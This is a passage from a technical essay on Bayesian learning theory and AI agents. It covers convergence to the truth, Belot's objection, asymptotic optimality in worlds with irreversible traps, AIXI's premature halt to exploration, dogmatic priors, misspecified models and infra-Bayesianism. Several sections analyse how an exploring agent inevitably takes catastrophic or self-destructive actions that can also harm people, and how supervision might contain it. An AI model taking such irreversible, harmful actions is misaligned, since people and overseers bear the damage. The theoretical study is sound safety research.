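Claims about the whole future are harder to learn than claims about the next step. Suppose an alarm may ring some day or never. The learner assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to "never" and 1/(2n(n+1)) to "it first rings on day n", which sums to the other half over all n. After 998 silent days, Bayes' rule gives a one in a thousand chance that the alarm will ever ring, but only a one in a million chance that it will ring the next day.

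The first number falls more slowly because it includes all the prior weight on later days, and silence so far does not count against the hypothesis that the alarm rings later. With some other priors, it falls even more slowly. If the share of the second half that lies beyond day n is 1/log₂(n+2), then after a million days of silence the learner still gives a chance of about one in 21 that the alarm will ever ring.

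With Solomonoff's prior, confidence that the alarm will never ring grows more slowly than any computable function, because some gigantic numbers, such as 10^(10^100), have very short descriptions. The hypothesis that the alarm first rings on day 10^(10^100) therefore has substantial weight, and nobody can wait long enough to rule it out.

No computable schedule can give, for every number k, a day N(k) by which the learner's doubt about "never" must be below 2^−k. If one could, a program could take k, compute N(k), and describe an alarm that first rings one day later. Apart from a fixed part, this program needs only about 2·log₂k bits to specify k, so the alarm has a prior weight of at least some constant times 1/k². On day N(k), all of that weight still counts as doubt, and for large k it is far more than 2^−k, which contradicts the schedule's bound.

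Confidence about the next day grows faster, in the sense that the learner can make only a limited number of large errors. Suppose the alarm never rings and the learner gave that possibility a prior weight of 2^−1000. Its daily probabilities of a ring can then add up to at most 1,000·ln 2, or about 693, so it can give a probability above one in a thousand on at most about 693,000 days. The bound doesn't determine which days those are, and some may come very late.

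### Do the theorems make Bayesians arrogant?

Belot, a philosopher, sees the certainty in Doob's theorem as a defect. Belot considers a learner who sees an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and must keep judging whether the whole sequence has some property, such as being periodic. The sequence might record, second by second, which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to the planet's centre. The learner can't settle the question from any finite record, because a periodic sequence can have an enormous period and a chaotic one can look periodic for a long time.

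Suppose the learner is open-minded, meaning that after any finite record, some further data would raise its probability for "periodic" to at least 1/2 and other data would lower it below 1/2. Alternating these two kinds of data produces a sequence that makes the learner change its mind infinitely often. Belot proves that such sequences are topologically typical, because all other sequences form a meagre set. Yet the learner gives the typical sequences a total probability of zero.

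Belot accepts that non-Bayesian methods face the same difficulty. But a Bayesian who adopts a prior must assign probability zero to the possibility that it will fail, while someone who adopts a non-Bayesian method might reasonably think that it could.

Adam Elga replied in 2016 that Bayesians can give up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Without it, a learner could assign probability 1/2 to the event never happening and spread the other 1/2 evenly over all the days on which it might happen, so that each single day has probability zero. However many days passed without the event, the learner would still consider "never" and "someday" equally likely. This learner admits a 50% chance that it will never find the truth.

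Elga's reply distinguishes long-run theorems, which need countable additivity, from short-run theorems, which don't. A learner that rejects countable additivity can still be 99.9% sure that the share of heads in 10,000 tosses will be within 0.02 of the coin's bias. The short-run theorems are the useful ones for a learner with finite data, so it loses little here by rejecting countable additivity. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) shows that some of the priors Elga's reply allows can lead a learner towards certainty in a falsehood, and that the learner cannot tell this apart from growing certain of a truth.

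Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, keeps the usual rules but treats infinite sequences, which nobody observes, as idealizations of very long finite records. If the prior rules out no finite record, then for any finite length, every sequence on which the learner succeeds begins the same way as some sequence on which it fails, and vice versa. Huttegger therefore uses a version of probability theory that ignores differences of probability zero, so the failures disappear.

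This makes the failures Belot describes less alarming, but it also weakens the reassurance. If a learner cannot determine from any finite record whether it is on a successful sequence, it also cannot determine that the promised convergence has begun. Huttegger's version ignores the differences to which the learner's own prior gives probability zero, and this is the source of Belot's complaint. Huttegger agrees that people should not overstate the value of convergence theorems.

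How common Belot's problem is depends on the question the learner faces. Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* considers learners that rule out no finite record and sorts questions by how data bear on them. If finite data always settle the question, the learner succeeds on every sequence. If finite data can settle it in only one direction, success is still topologically typical. For more complex questions, such as Belot's question about periodicity, success may not be typical. For any computable prior that rules out no finite record, Zaffora Blando constructs other questions on which failure is typical.

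Finite data can show that the alarm rings but not that it never will, so success is typical. A learner that gives "never" no prior weight succeeds on every sequence in which the alarm rings but fails on the one in which it doesn't, which may be the case of interest. A learner that gives "never" some weight succeeds there too, but possibly at a rate as uncomputably slow as that of Solomonoff's prior, so typical success is no evidence that a learner will succeed in good time.

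### Consistency as a minimum requirement

A more modest defence is that a method should at least be consistent, because one that would go wrong even with unlimited data is suspect. Huttegger calls convergence to the truth a "minimal desideratum" for learning from experience.

The three-peaked example supports this view, because the failure in the limit exposed a flaw in a prior that statisticians had thought reasonable. Diaconis and Freedman still accept some inconsistent priors. They argue that a statistician who really holds a precise prior should use it and can ignore failures that have probability zero under it. For everyone else, they recommend testing the prior without taking a limit, by generating imaginary data from some possible truth, computing the posterior, and checking whether it looks acceptable.

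Consistency guarantees little about a learner's performance on finite data. The gambler with a uniform prior estimated a payoff probability of 2/3 after 67 payoffs in 100 pulls. Suppose a second gambler has a prior equivalent to having seen a million losing pulls, which adds a million to the denominator of the estimate. Both priors are consistent for every possible payoff rate, but after the same 100 pulls the second gambler's estimate is 0.00007. If the true rate is 2/3, the second gambler needs about 66 million pulls to get within 0.01 of it. The two gamblers' estimates differ after any finite number of pulls. More generally, for any finite record and any value strictly between 0 and 1, some consistent prior gives that value as its estimate.

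An inconsistent learner can also perform well. A gambler who always adds 0.001 to the observed share of payoffs is inconsistent, but for many millions of pulls will be much closer to the truth than the second gambler.

Solomonoff's learner has the same freedom, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. A different language could give the true environment a weight of 2^−1,000,000 instead of 2^−1000. The learner would still converge, but the bound on its excess loss would be a million bits instead of a thousand.

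## What happens to an agent that tries everything when some mistakes are permanent?

Unlike a Bayesian learner that only watches, an agent that acts in the world can do damage. It may do something it can never undo, possibly while it is still learning.

Suppose an agent knows it is in one of two worlds. In the left-good world, going left at the first step brings a reward of 1 at that step and every later one, while going right brings 0 forever. In the right-good world, the rewards are swapped. Nothing the agent does after the first step changes its rewards.

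No policy has low regret in both worlds. Leike, who takes the example from a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter, notes that an agent that goes left has no regret in the left-good world but a regret of m after m steps in the right-good world. Choosing at random doesn't help, because an agent that goes left with probability p has an expected regret of pm in the right-good world and (1 − p)m in the left-good world, and at least one of these is m/2 or more.

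After a single step the agent knows for certain which world it is in, but it can no longer use the knowledge. Only information it had before that step could have helped, so the problem is not slow learning.

### Optimal from here on

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed asymptotic optimality as a standard that an agent can meet even in worlds with traps. The strong version requires the gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value to shrink to zero in every environment of a given class, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time. An agent can meet the standard despite traps because the best achievable value is the most that any policy could still earn from the agent's current position, not from the start.

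Under this standard, a mistake that lowers the reward the agent can still get also lowers the benchmark. If the agent goes right in the left-good world, it gets 0 from the second step on, but so would any other policy from there, so the gap is 0. Every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for this pair of worlds, even though every policy has linear regret in one of them. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent counts as optimal even if it walks into a "hell" it can't escape, and they suspect that no theory of learning in worlds with traps can avoid this. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) give a more extreme example in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. An agent that destroys itself at the first step is asymptotically optimal, because it gets 0 from then on whatever it does.

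The standard is still hard to meet if the class contains every computable environment, as Solomonoff's list of hypotheses does. The fading explorer from the casino, which explores in round t with probability 1/t, does not meet it. Suppose a valuable door opens only in rounds 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on. The explorer's chances of exploring in those rounds add up to 1/2, and there is a 58% chance that it explores in none of them.

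Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for this class, at least with a computable discount scheme. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". But in another computable environment, identical up to that point, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever, and the agent never finds out. A randomizing agent can avoid this problem because, like the fading explorer, it can explore ever more rarely without ever stopping.

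Several randomizing or information-seeking agents meet some version of the standard. They all explore for long stretches, because a reward may lie many steps away. The relevant length is the effective horizon, the number of steps that carry nearly all of the discounted weight. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99% of the weight.

- Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from the agent's posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again. The true environment keeps some posterior probability, so the agent keeps drawing it. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, report that the expected gap tends to 0.
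- BayesExp calculates how much it could expect to learn by exploring for an effective horizon. It explores whenever this exceeds a threshold that slowly falls to 0. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon does not grow too fast.
- Inq, the agent in the 2019 paper, considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length and is more likely to follow those from which it expects to learn more. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so its exploration dies out. It is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon stays bounded.

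Inq also shows that such a guarantee implies little about any realistic period. To complete an expedition of m steps, Inq must randomly choose to continue at every step, and the probability of doing so is at most 1/(m²(m+1)) each time. For ten steps, that is at most 1/1,100 per step, so Inq completes a given ten-step expedition less than once in 10^30 attempts, unless its other rules happen to pick the same actions.

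No program can run any of these agents exactly for the full class of computable environments. Cohen and colleagues tested approximate versions that planned at most six steps ahead, in small grid worlds where the agent had to find a cell that dispensed rewards. Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling on a 10×10 grid, and better than Thompson sampling on a 20×20 grid. Exploring for information can therefore work well in practice when its only drawback is the time it takes.

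### Why trying everything leads to destruction

In their 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues asked what happens to such agents in a world where exploration can be fatal. Their main theorem concerns events, meaning anything whose occurrence can be determined from the agent's complete history of actions, observations and rewards. An event remains accessible if, in some recognizable situation that recurs infinitely often, a fixed plan of limited length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. Otherwise it becomes inaccessible.

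The theorem also relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's value in the true environment is assumed not to approach 1, so the agent never settles into near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

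The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose a robot passes a cliff every day and never steps over the edge. A rival world could be identical to the true one until the robot first steps over the edge, after which it gets the maximum reward forever. A program can compute this world's probabilities, so the robot's guarantee must cover it. The robot would behave the same way in both worlds, because it never steps over the edge and so never observes a difference.

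In the rival world, the best policy has a value of 1 each time the robot stands at the edge, since a single step over it earns the maximum reward forever. By the No Heaven assumption, the robot's own value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap never closes, so the robot cannot be strongly asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for a rival world where the maximum reward starts on the second step over the edge, or the thousandth, so no finite number of tries is enough. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to longer plans one action at a time, showing that an agent that completes the first nine steps of a plan infinitely often must also take the tenth infinitely often.

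If each try causes the event with probability at least ε, the probability that n separate tries all fail to cause it is at most (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 1/1,000, this bound is about one in 22,000 after 10,000 tries, and it tends to 0 as the number of tries grows.

When the event is the agent's own destruction, the theorem implies that the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would lose a huge amount of capability this way, since a person can destroy themselves with just a pen. They add that a chess program that can't destroy itself is not incapacitated in any ordinary sense. The result does not depend on a particular definition of destruction, and it also applies to events that harm other people.

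The No Heaven assumption excludes worlds in which the agent can stop exploring because it already gets nearly the maximum reward forever. Designers could create such a world by permanently giving the agent maximum reward and letting it recognize this, but that would basically freeze its policy. The claim about every possible strongly optimal agent needs the assumption, but Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even without it. For weakly optimal agents in general, Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result under the same assumption: a given event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that opportunities for it no longer take up a positive share of the agent's time.

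The theorem shows that strong asymptotic optimality can't serve as a safety guarantee, because in a dangerous world any agent with this property will eventually take the dangerous action. But the theorem is also asymptotic, so it doesn't imply that an agent with a finite life will destroy itself.

It also depends on which worlds the guarantee covers. The robot has to test the cliff because its guarantee includes worlds where stepping off is wonderful. If its designers had ruled those worlds out, it could stay on the path and still have a guarantee for all the others. One of the authors wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would lead to flight, and was bothered that only jumping could settle the question. Most people are content to rule this out using knowledge they got without jumping.

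### The agent that stops exploring too soon

An agent might instead weigh the risks and explore only when it expects to gain from it. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, does this by combining a prior like Solomonoff's over all computable environments with a policy that maximizes expected discounted reward. It has no separate incentive to explore, so it tries something new only when it expects that to increase its total discounted reward.

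A simplified example from Cohen and colleagues shows how such an agent can give up. One action always pays 1/2. The other pays 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never paying, and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to it starting to pay at step i, for each i ≥ 0. Its discount factor is 0.9.

At step 0, the second action already pays with probability 1/4. If the agent tries it once, keeps it if it pays, and otherwise returns to the safe action, its expected value is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe, so exploring is worthwhile. Suppose it tries the action again at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will never pay is now 102/103. Another try would lower the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at most 0.456, so it plays safe forever. If the second action starts paying at step 200,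 the agent earns half of what it could from then on.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayesian agent of this kind is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, so the problem isn't limited to one prior. Leike's version of the proof uses an environment in which exploring yields almost no reward for a whole effective horizon. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, so if it kept exploring, it would come to expect almost no reward from doing so. Since it also knows a safe option worth 1/2, it must eventually stop exploring. The environment can then change in a way that the agent would notice only by exploring.

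A bad prior can prevent an agent from exploring. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic prior" that keeps AIXI following any chosen computable policy, even a poor one, as long as AIXI expects that policy to earn more than some small reward ε. In the version in Leike's thesis with ε = 0.01, the prior leaves every environment at least 1% of its original weight. The other 99% goes to copies of the environments that behave identically while the agent follows the chosen policy, but give zero reward forever once it deviates.

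As long as the agent obeys, each copy makes the same predictions as its original, so no observation can tell them apart. The agent remains 99% sure that deviating leads to permanent misery, so it expects deviating to earn at most 1% of the maximum reward. Suppose its task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and the chosen policy gets only every third bit right. The agent then earns an average of 1/3 per step forever, although random guessing would earn 1/2.

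The same change of prior would hardly affect a learner that only observes. Every environment keeps at least 1% of its original weight, so the learner's total log loss can rise by at most log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. But an agent that acts can lose most of the reward it would ever have earned, because its beliefs determine which data it sees.

Dogmatic priors are contrived, and AIXI with a one-step horizon succeeds at sequence prediction because threats about the future don't affect it. But Leike and Hutter note that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior that would exclude the bad ones, and Orseau's theorem holds for all priors.

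An agent can also do better by stopping exploration early. In another of Leike's examples, one known slot machine always pays 1 − ε, one of n others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With n = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the Bayesian agent, which lacks the asymptotic guarantee, plays the known machine and falls 1 short of the best possible total over 1,000 rounds. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines before finding the best one, and falls about 500 short.

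### The dilemma

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the standard remedy for AIXI's failures, which is to add exploration, for instance by Thompson sampling. But in a world with traps, exploration brings back the danger of destruction. Leike states the dilemma in a form suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord: an agent either ends up in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

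The robot at the cliff must take seriously a hidden heaven, while the agent with the dogmatic prior takes seriously a hidden hell. Nothing in their experience rules out either possibility. Staying on the safe path cannot show which of them is right, and the only experiment that could may be fatal.

Other general standards of optimality don't easily solve this problem. Leike shows that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. For any policy, some environment rewards that policy and punishes all others. Bayesian optimality depends on the prior, and low regret is impossible in general. Leike concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only nontrivial standard an agent can meet that doesn't depend on a prior. But asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps.

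Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable that AIXI stops exploring. They give up asymptotic optimality and propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. Others keep the guarantee and question how common traps are.

### How forgiving is the world?

Regret theory usually assumes ergodicity, which here means that an agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen and colleagues object that relying on this assumption when it is false can do more harm than relying on most other false simplifications. An algorithm that assumes bell-shaped noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has another shape, but one that assumes every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically when one isn't, because it ignores the possibility of catastrophe.

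Leike and colleagues use a weaker assumption called recoverability. Suppose one agent follows the best policy from the start, while another follows the worst policy until step t and then switches to the best one. The environment is recoverable if the difference in their expected value from step t on tends to 0 as t grows. In the left-good world, the difference stays at 1. In a recoverable environment, any agent whose expected gap tends to 0 also has sublinear regret, provided the discount scheme meets mild conditions. Thompson sampling therefore regains the stronger guarantee, which compares it with an agent that follows the best policy from the start.

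Whether an environment counts as recoverable depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose that recovering from any mistake takes 100 steps without reward. With γ = 0.99, those steps account for 63% of the agent's remaining value, however late the mistake comes, so the environment is not recoverable even though the agent can recover from every mistake. Leike and colleagues suggest weighting step t by e^(−√t)/√t, which makes the agent's horizon grow over time. The share taken up by the same 100 steps then falls toward zero, from about 5% at step one million to 0.005% at step one trillion, so the environment is recoverable.

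A growing horizon can also correct the opposite failure, exploring too little. According to Leike, a Bayesian agent that considers only ergodic worlds with finitely many states is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon keeps growing. Exploring such a world takes a limited number of steps. Those steps eventually become a negligible part of the future the agent cares about, so even a dogmatic agent then has a reason to explore.

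But these theorems give no rate of convergence, and they don't apply if the agent can reach even one serious trap in the true world. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes the real world as full of traps, most notably death, and identifies how an agent should deal with them as a major open problem. An agent also can't safely test whether its world is recoverable, because it would have to make the mistake to find out whether it could recover.

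Designers can let an agent explore where its mistakes are recoverable. A chess program that plays against itself can lose a million games, because it can always start another. Cohen and colleagues list simulated exploration, for example for driving agents, among the existing approaches to safe exploration. After a simulated crash, the agent can restart and keep what it learned. But the guarantee then applies to the simulator, and it extends to real roads only as far as the simulator reproduces them. If the simulated ice is less slippery than real ice, unlimited practice will make the agent excellent at driving only on the simulated ice.

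Supervision could do something similar for a machine in the real world. Supervisors could keep it away from cliffs and repair whatever it breaks while it learns what is safe to learn. But an asymptotic guarantee for all computable environments requires the machine to keep trying everything after the supervision ends. If the supervisors never stop protecting it, destruction stays inaccessible, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. That may be acceptable for a machine with a narrow task, such as sorting parcels, but less so for one meant to act widely in the world.

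A related approach lets the agent take only actions that probably allow it to return to its current state. This requires no fence, but the agent must already know which actions are reversible. If it gets that knowledge from a model, its safety depends on the model being right about actions the agent has never tried.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy gives a more general reason for optimism in the discussion below *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, an online post about safety guarantees. Kosoy suggests assuming that, except in catastrophes, an agent following some baseline policy could always return to the best possible course without taking too long. Kosoy responds to the objection that this is usually impossible in the real world by saying that most actions that look reasonable have no very important irreversible consequences. If so, the assumption holds approximately, and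 the agent's performance should be optimal to within the accuracy of that approximation.

The reply fits everyday experience, since people often try new foods, routes and jobs and rarely ruin their lives by doing so. But it covers only actions that look reasonable, and an agent with a guarantee for all computable environments must also try actions that don't. The reply therefore supports a more restricted agent that has a reliable way to judge which actions are reasonable.

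It also matters how many actions "most" leaves out. If one reasonable-looking action in a million does important and irreversible harm, a person who makes ten real decisions a day will wait about 270 years on average for the first such accident, while an agent that acts once a second will wait about 12 days.

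## What can be guaranteed when the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses?

Most of the Bayesian results so far assume realizability. No real machine can work through Solomonoff's list of hypotheses, which is so broad that it makes this assumption look mild. Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that realizability fails for any agent that is part of the world it learns about.

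### An agent smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant contrast two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and a handset. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might be, and none of these games contains him. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand. AIXI resembles Alexei because no program can compute what it does, so it is always bigger than the computable worlds it has to learn.

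Emmy's first problem is that the world is too large for her to represent in full. An agent with n bits of memory can be in at most 2^n memory states. A world that contains this memory and one more bit has at least twice as many states, so the agent cannot represent each of them separately. For a real machine, the rest of the world also includes its own processor, other computers and several billion people.

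A short set of laws might still describe a huge world. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent could know the true physics and the starting conditions but be able to work out only very roughly what follows from them. Bayes' rule compares each hypothesis's predictions with what happens, so a Bayesian learner can't use a law whose predictions it can't calculate. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) calls this limit irreflexivity, meaning that an agent can't specify a hypothesis computationally more complex than itself.

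Self-reference causes a different problem, which more memory would not solve. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, someone is drawing a map of a road that is still being built. The builders will see the map and build the road so that the map is wrong. No map can then be accurate, however much paper the mapmaker has.

### Agents that model each other

Game theorists met this difficulty when they asked how players could learn to predict one another. A player's prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the other players' actual behaviour. This condition is realizability for games, and it can be impossible to satisfy.

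Suppose a program forecasts, round by round, whether its opponent will play heads or tails. The opponent runs a copy of the forecaster and plays whichever side gets the lower probability. If the forecaster had given this opponent a prior weight of 2^−1000, its total log loss could never exceed 1,000 bits, by the bound that holds for Solomonoff's learner. But the forecaster gives each actual play a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per round and passes 1,000 bits by round 1,001. The same argument rules out any other positive prior weight, so the opponent cannot be among the forecaster's hypotheses. Every computable forecaster has such an opponent, which needs only slightly more computing than the forecaster does.

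If two agents each try to predict the other by running its program, neither ever finishes. Game theory usually avoids such paradoxes through equilibrium. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player picks each move with probability 1/3, and neither can gain by predicting the other. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this approach tells the players what their world is like without explaining how they could learn it.

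Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed a more general solution in 2015, called reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that themselves consult it, and answers at random where any definite answer would be false. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will play heads with a probability above 1/2, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if the answer is no. The only consistent outcome is that the oracle answers yes half the time and the program plays heads half the time. With such an oracle, agents can include each other among their hypotheses, which removes the paradox. However, the agents need unlimited processing power, so the problem of size remains.

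*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends this line of work to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, treating their own behaviour as another unknown fact about the world. Suppose such an agent plays against a copy of itself, and each player can cooperate or betray the other. One of the agent's hypotheses is that a single program controls both players, which would make its own cooperation evidence that the other player will cooperate too. Cooperating can then look best, even though betrayal would earn a higher reward against any fixed move. An agent that models only the world outside itself misses this connection. But the idealized versions of these agents start from a prior like Solomonoff's, so no real machine can run them exactly either.

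### A coin that fits neither hypothesis

Suppose a Bayesian learner considers two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time, and starts with equal confidence in both. The coin is actually fair, so neither hypothesis is true.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis by 0.6/0.4, and each tail divides them by 0.6/0.4, so the log-odds move up or down by 0.405 with every flip. Because the coin is fair, these steps form a random walk with no tendency to return to even odds. After 10,000 flips the log-odds have a standard deviation of about 40, and log-odds of only 4.6 mean 99% confidence. The learner then has a 91% chance of being more than 99% sure of one of its two hypotheses, and a 73% chance of giving one of them odds of more than a million to one.

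The walk also crosses zero infinitely often with probability 1, so the learner never permanently settles on one hypothesis. The crossings become rarer, so it can look settled for a long time, but it has a 94% chance of switching at least once between flip 10,000 and flip 1,000,000. More data make the learner's confidence more extreme without making the learner more accurate.

How much this matters depends on what the learner does with its beliefs. Its probability for heads on the next flip is off by only about 0.1. But if it is sure of the 60% hypothesis, it will pay 59 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. The ticket is worth 50 cents on average, so someone who knows the coin is fair can make an average of 9 cents per flip by selling the learner these tickets, then sell it tickets on tails when it switches to favoring tails.

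A richer set of hypotheses would solve the problem for this coin, since a learner with a uniform prior over all biases would converge to 50%. Gelb tests that learner on coins whose flips follow a fixed pattern. If heads and tails alternate, it still converges to 50%, which misses the pattern but is a reasonable summary. If the coin produces one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the estimate never settles. At the end of each long run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that will not appear in the next run. It favours the wrong side for about the first third of every run. Someone who always predicted a repeat of the last flip would be wrong once per run.

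### The closest hypothesis

Robert Berk showed in the 1960s that, with independent observations and under fairly strong conditions, a misspecified learner's posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest relative entropy. Relative entropy here means the extra log loss per observation that a forecaster suffers, on average, from using a given hypothesis instead of the true probabilities. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) extended this result to data in which each observation can depend on the whole past.

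In Shalizi's theorem, the posterior probability of a hypothesis shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between its relative entropy and the lowest among the hypotheses. If the learner with the fair coin considers 40% and 55%, the relative entropies are 0.0204 and 0.0050 (in natural units). After 10,000 flips the log-odds favour 55% by about 154, with a standard deviation of 30, so the learner is practically certain of the better hypothesis. With 40% and 60%, the relative entropies are equal. The theorem then implies only that the learner ends up believing one or the other, which was already certain because it considers no other hypotheses.

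The theorem also requires conditions that a designer may be unable to check. After every new observation, some version of the hypothesis "everything observed so far will now repeat forever" fits the past perfectly. If such hypotheses have too much prior weight, they can dominate the posterior even though each of them soon fails. To exclude this, Shalizi has to assume that the prior suits the process that generates the data, which the designer does not know. Conditions on the prior alone do not seem to be enough, at least with Shalizi's methods.

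Even when the posterior converges, the hypothesis closest to past data can be dangerous to act on. Suppose the controller of a chemical plant considers two models. The careless model predicts all ordinary readings perfectly but puts the chance that opening a certain valve causes a leak at one in a million. The cautious model gives the correct chance of 1/2 but is slightly wrong about ordinary readings, which adds 0.001 bits per step to its prediction loss. Each time the valve opens, the careless model's loss is on average about 9 bits higher than the cautious model's.

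If the valve opened once in a million steps of training, the careless model lost 9 bits and the cautious model lost 1,000, so the controller is now virtually certain that the valve is safe. If it starts opening the valve whenever that is convenient, it will take about 110 openings, and 55 leaks, to abandon that belief. It then leaves the valve shut, but the careless model gains 0.001 bits with every ordinary step and recovers the loss from one opening in about 9,000 steps. The controller therefore opens the valve again about every 9,000 steps for as long as the plant survives.

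Relative entropy averages over situations, weighting each by how often it occurred. Like log loss, it ignores the stakes. It also ignores how often each situation will occur once the agent acts on what it has learned. Demski and Garrabrant add that without realizability, the learner's probabilities may be badly calibrated, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and it may misidentify what causes what.

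### Competing with experts

One repair is to judge the learner against its own hypotheses instead of against the truth. The argument behind the 1,000-bit bound for Solomonoff's learner uses only the prior weight of the true environment, so it also applies to a false hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant therefore suggest treating hypotheses as experts and the posterior as the learner's trust in them. If a learner gives an expert a prior weight of w, its total loss exceeds that expert's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, whatever data it sees.

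Similar methods work for losses other than log loss. In the best-known one, the learner starts by giving N experts equal weight and in each round follows one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. It then multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the expert's loss in that round, between 0 and 1, and η is a small fixed number. With a suitable η, the learner's expected total loss after T rounds exceeds that of the best expert by at most √(T·ln(N)/2). For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 186, or less than 0.02 per round.

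The proof requires no assumption about where the losses come from. An opponent could even choose them, as long as it could not foresee the learner's random choices. Whenever the learner expects a large loss, the experts it trusts are doing badly, so the total amount of trust shrinks quickly. But the total cannot fall below the trust that remains in the best expert. The resulting guarantee holds in finite time, even if none of the experts describes the true world.

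The weakness of this guarantee is that it compares the learner only with its own hypotheses, which may all be poor. The learner with the 40% and 60% hypotheses never does more than one bit worse than the better of the two, but over 10,000 flips of the fair coin it loses on average about 270 bits more than someone who always forecasts 50%.

The benchmark also becomes less meaningful when actions affect what happens later. Suppose an investor follows a reckless adviser for a year, goes bankrupt, and then starts following a careful one. The bound compares the investor's losses with what the careful adviser would have lost in each situation the investor reached, including bankruptcy. It does not compare them with the losses of someone who took the careful advice from the beginning. This is why a bound on AIXI's predictions does not carry over to its actions. According to Demski and Garrabrant,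 every known optimality result for AIXI's actions requires realizability.

Another approach keeps one approximate model and adds a term to the regret bound for the model's error. If the error adds 0.01 to the bound per step, the extra term is 10,000 after a million steps, which may be tolerable. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, object that this approach usually requires the model to be nearly right in every state, whereas realistic approximations tend to be accurate only within some region. The controller's careless model, for example, was nearly perfect except at the valve.

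### Hypotheses that leave things open

People don't need a model of the rest of the universe to learn that a hot stove burns. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to give artificial agents the same ability. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes it as a way to analyse reinforcement learning when we cannot assume that the environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

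An ordinary hypothesis is a single probability distribution over what will happen, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is true if the world always stays within the set. For the coin, one such hypothesis is that the chance of heads may change in any way from flip to flip but always stays between 40% and 60%. This is true of the fair coin, even though the agent has no hypothesis that the chance is always 50%.

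The agent judges each action by the worst expected result that the set allows, and picks the action whose worst result is best. It would pay at most 40 cents each for the heads ticket and the tails ticket, so it refuses the bets that ruined the Bayesian. But it also refuses a 45-cent ticket that would have been a bargain.

Gelb uses another bet to show why a set of distributions can be better than a single one. Two yes-or-no questions each have an even chance of either answer. Omega, who knows the answers and can predict how its opponent will bet, chooses which question to ask. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian who thinks each bet has an even chance of winning, accepts. But Omega asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one, so he wins only when he would be right about both, which happens a quarter of the time. He loses 47.5 cents per round on average.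 Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how Omega chooses. For every way she could bet, some distribution in her set gives her an expected loss, so she declines and loses nothing.

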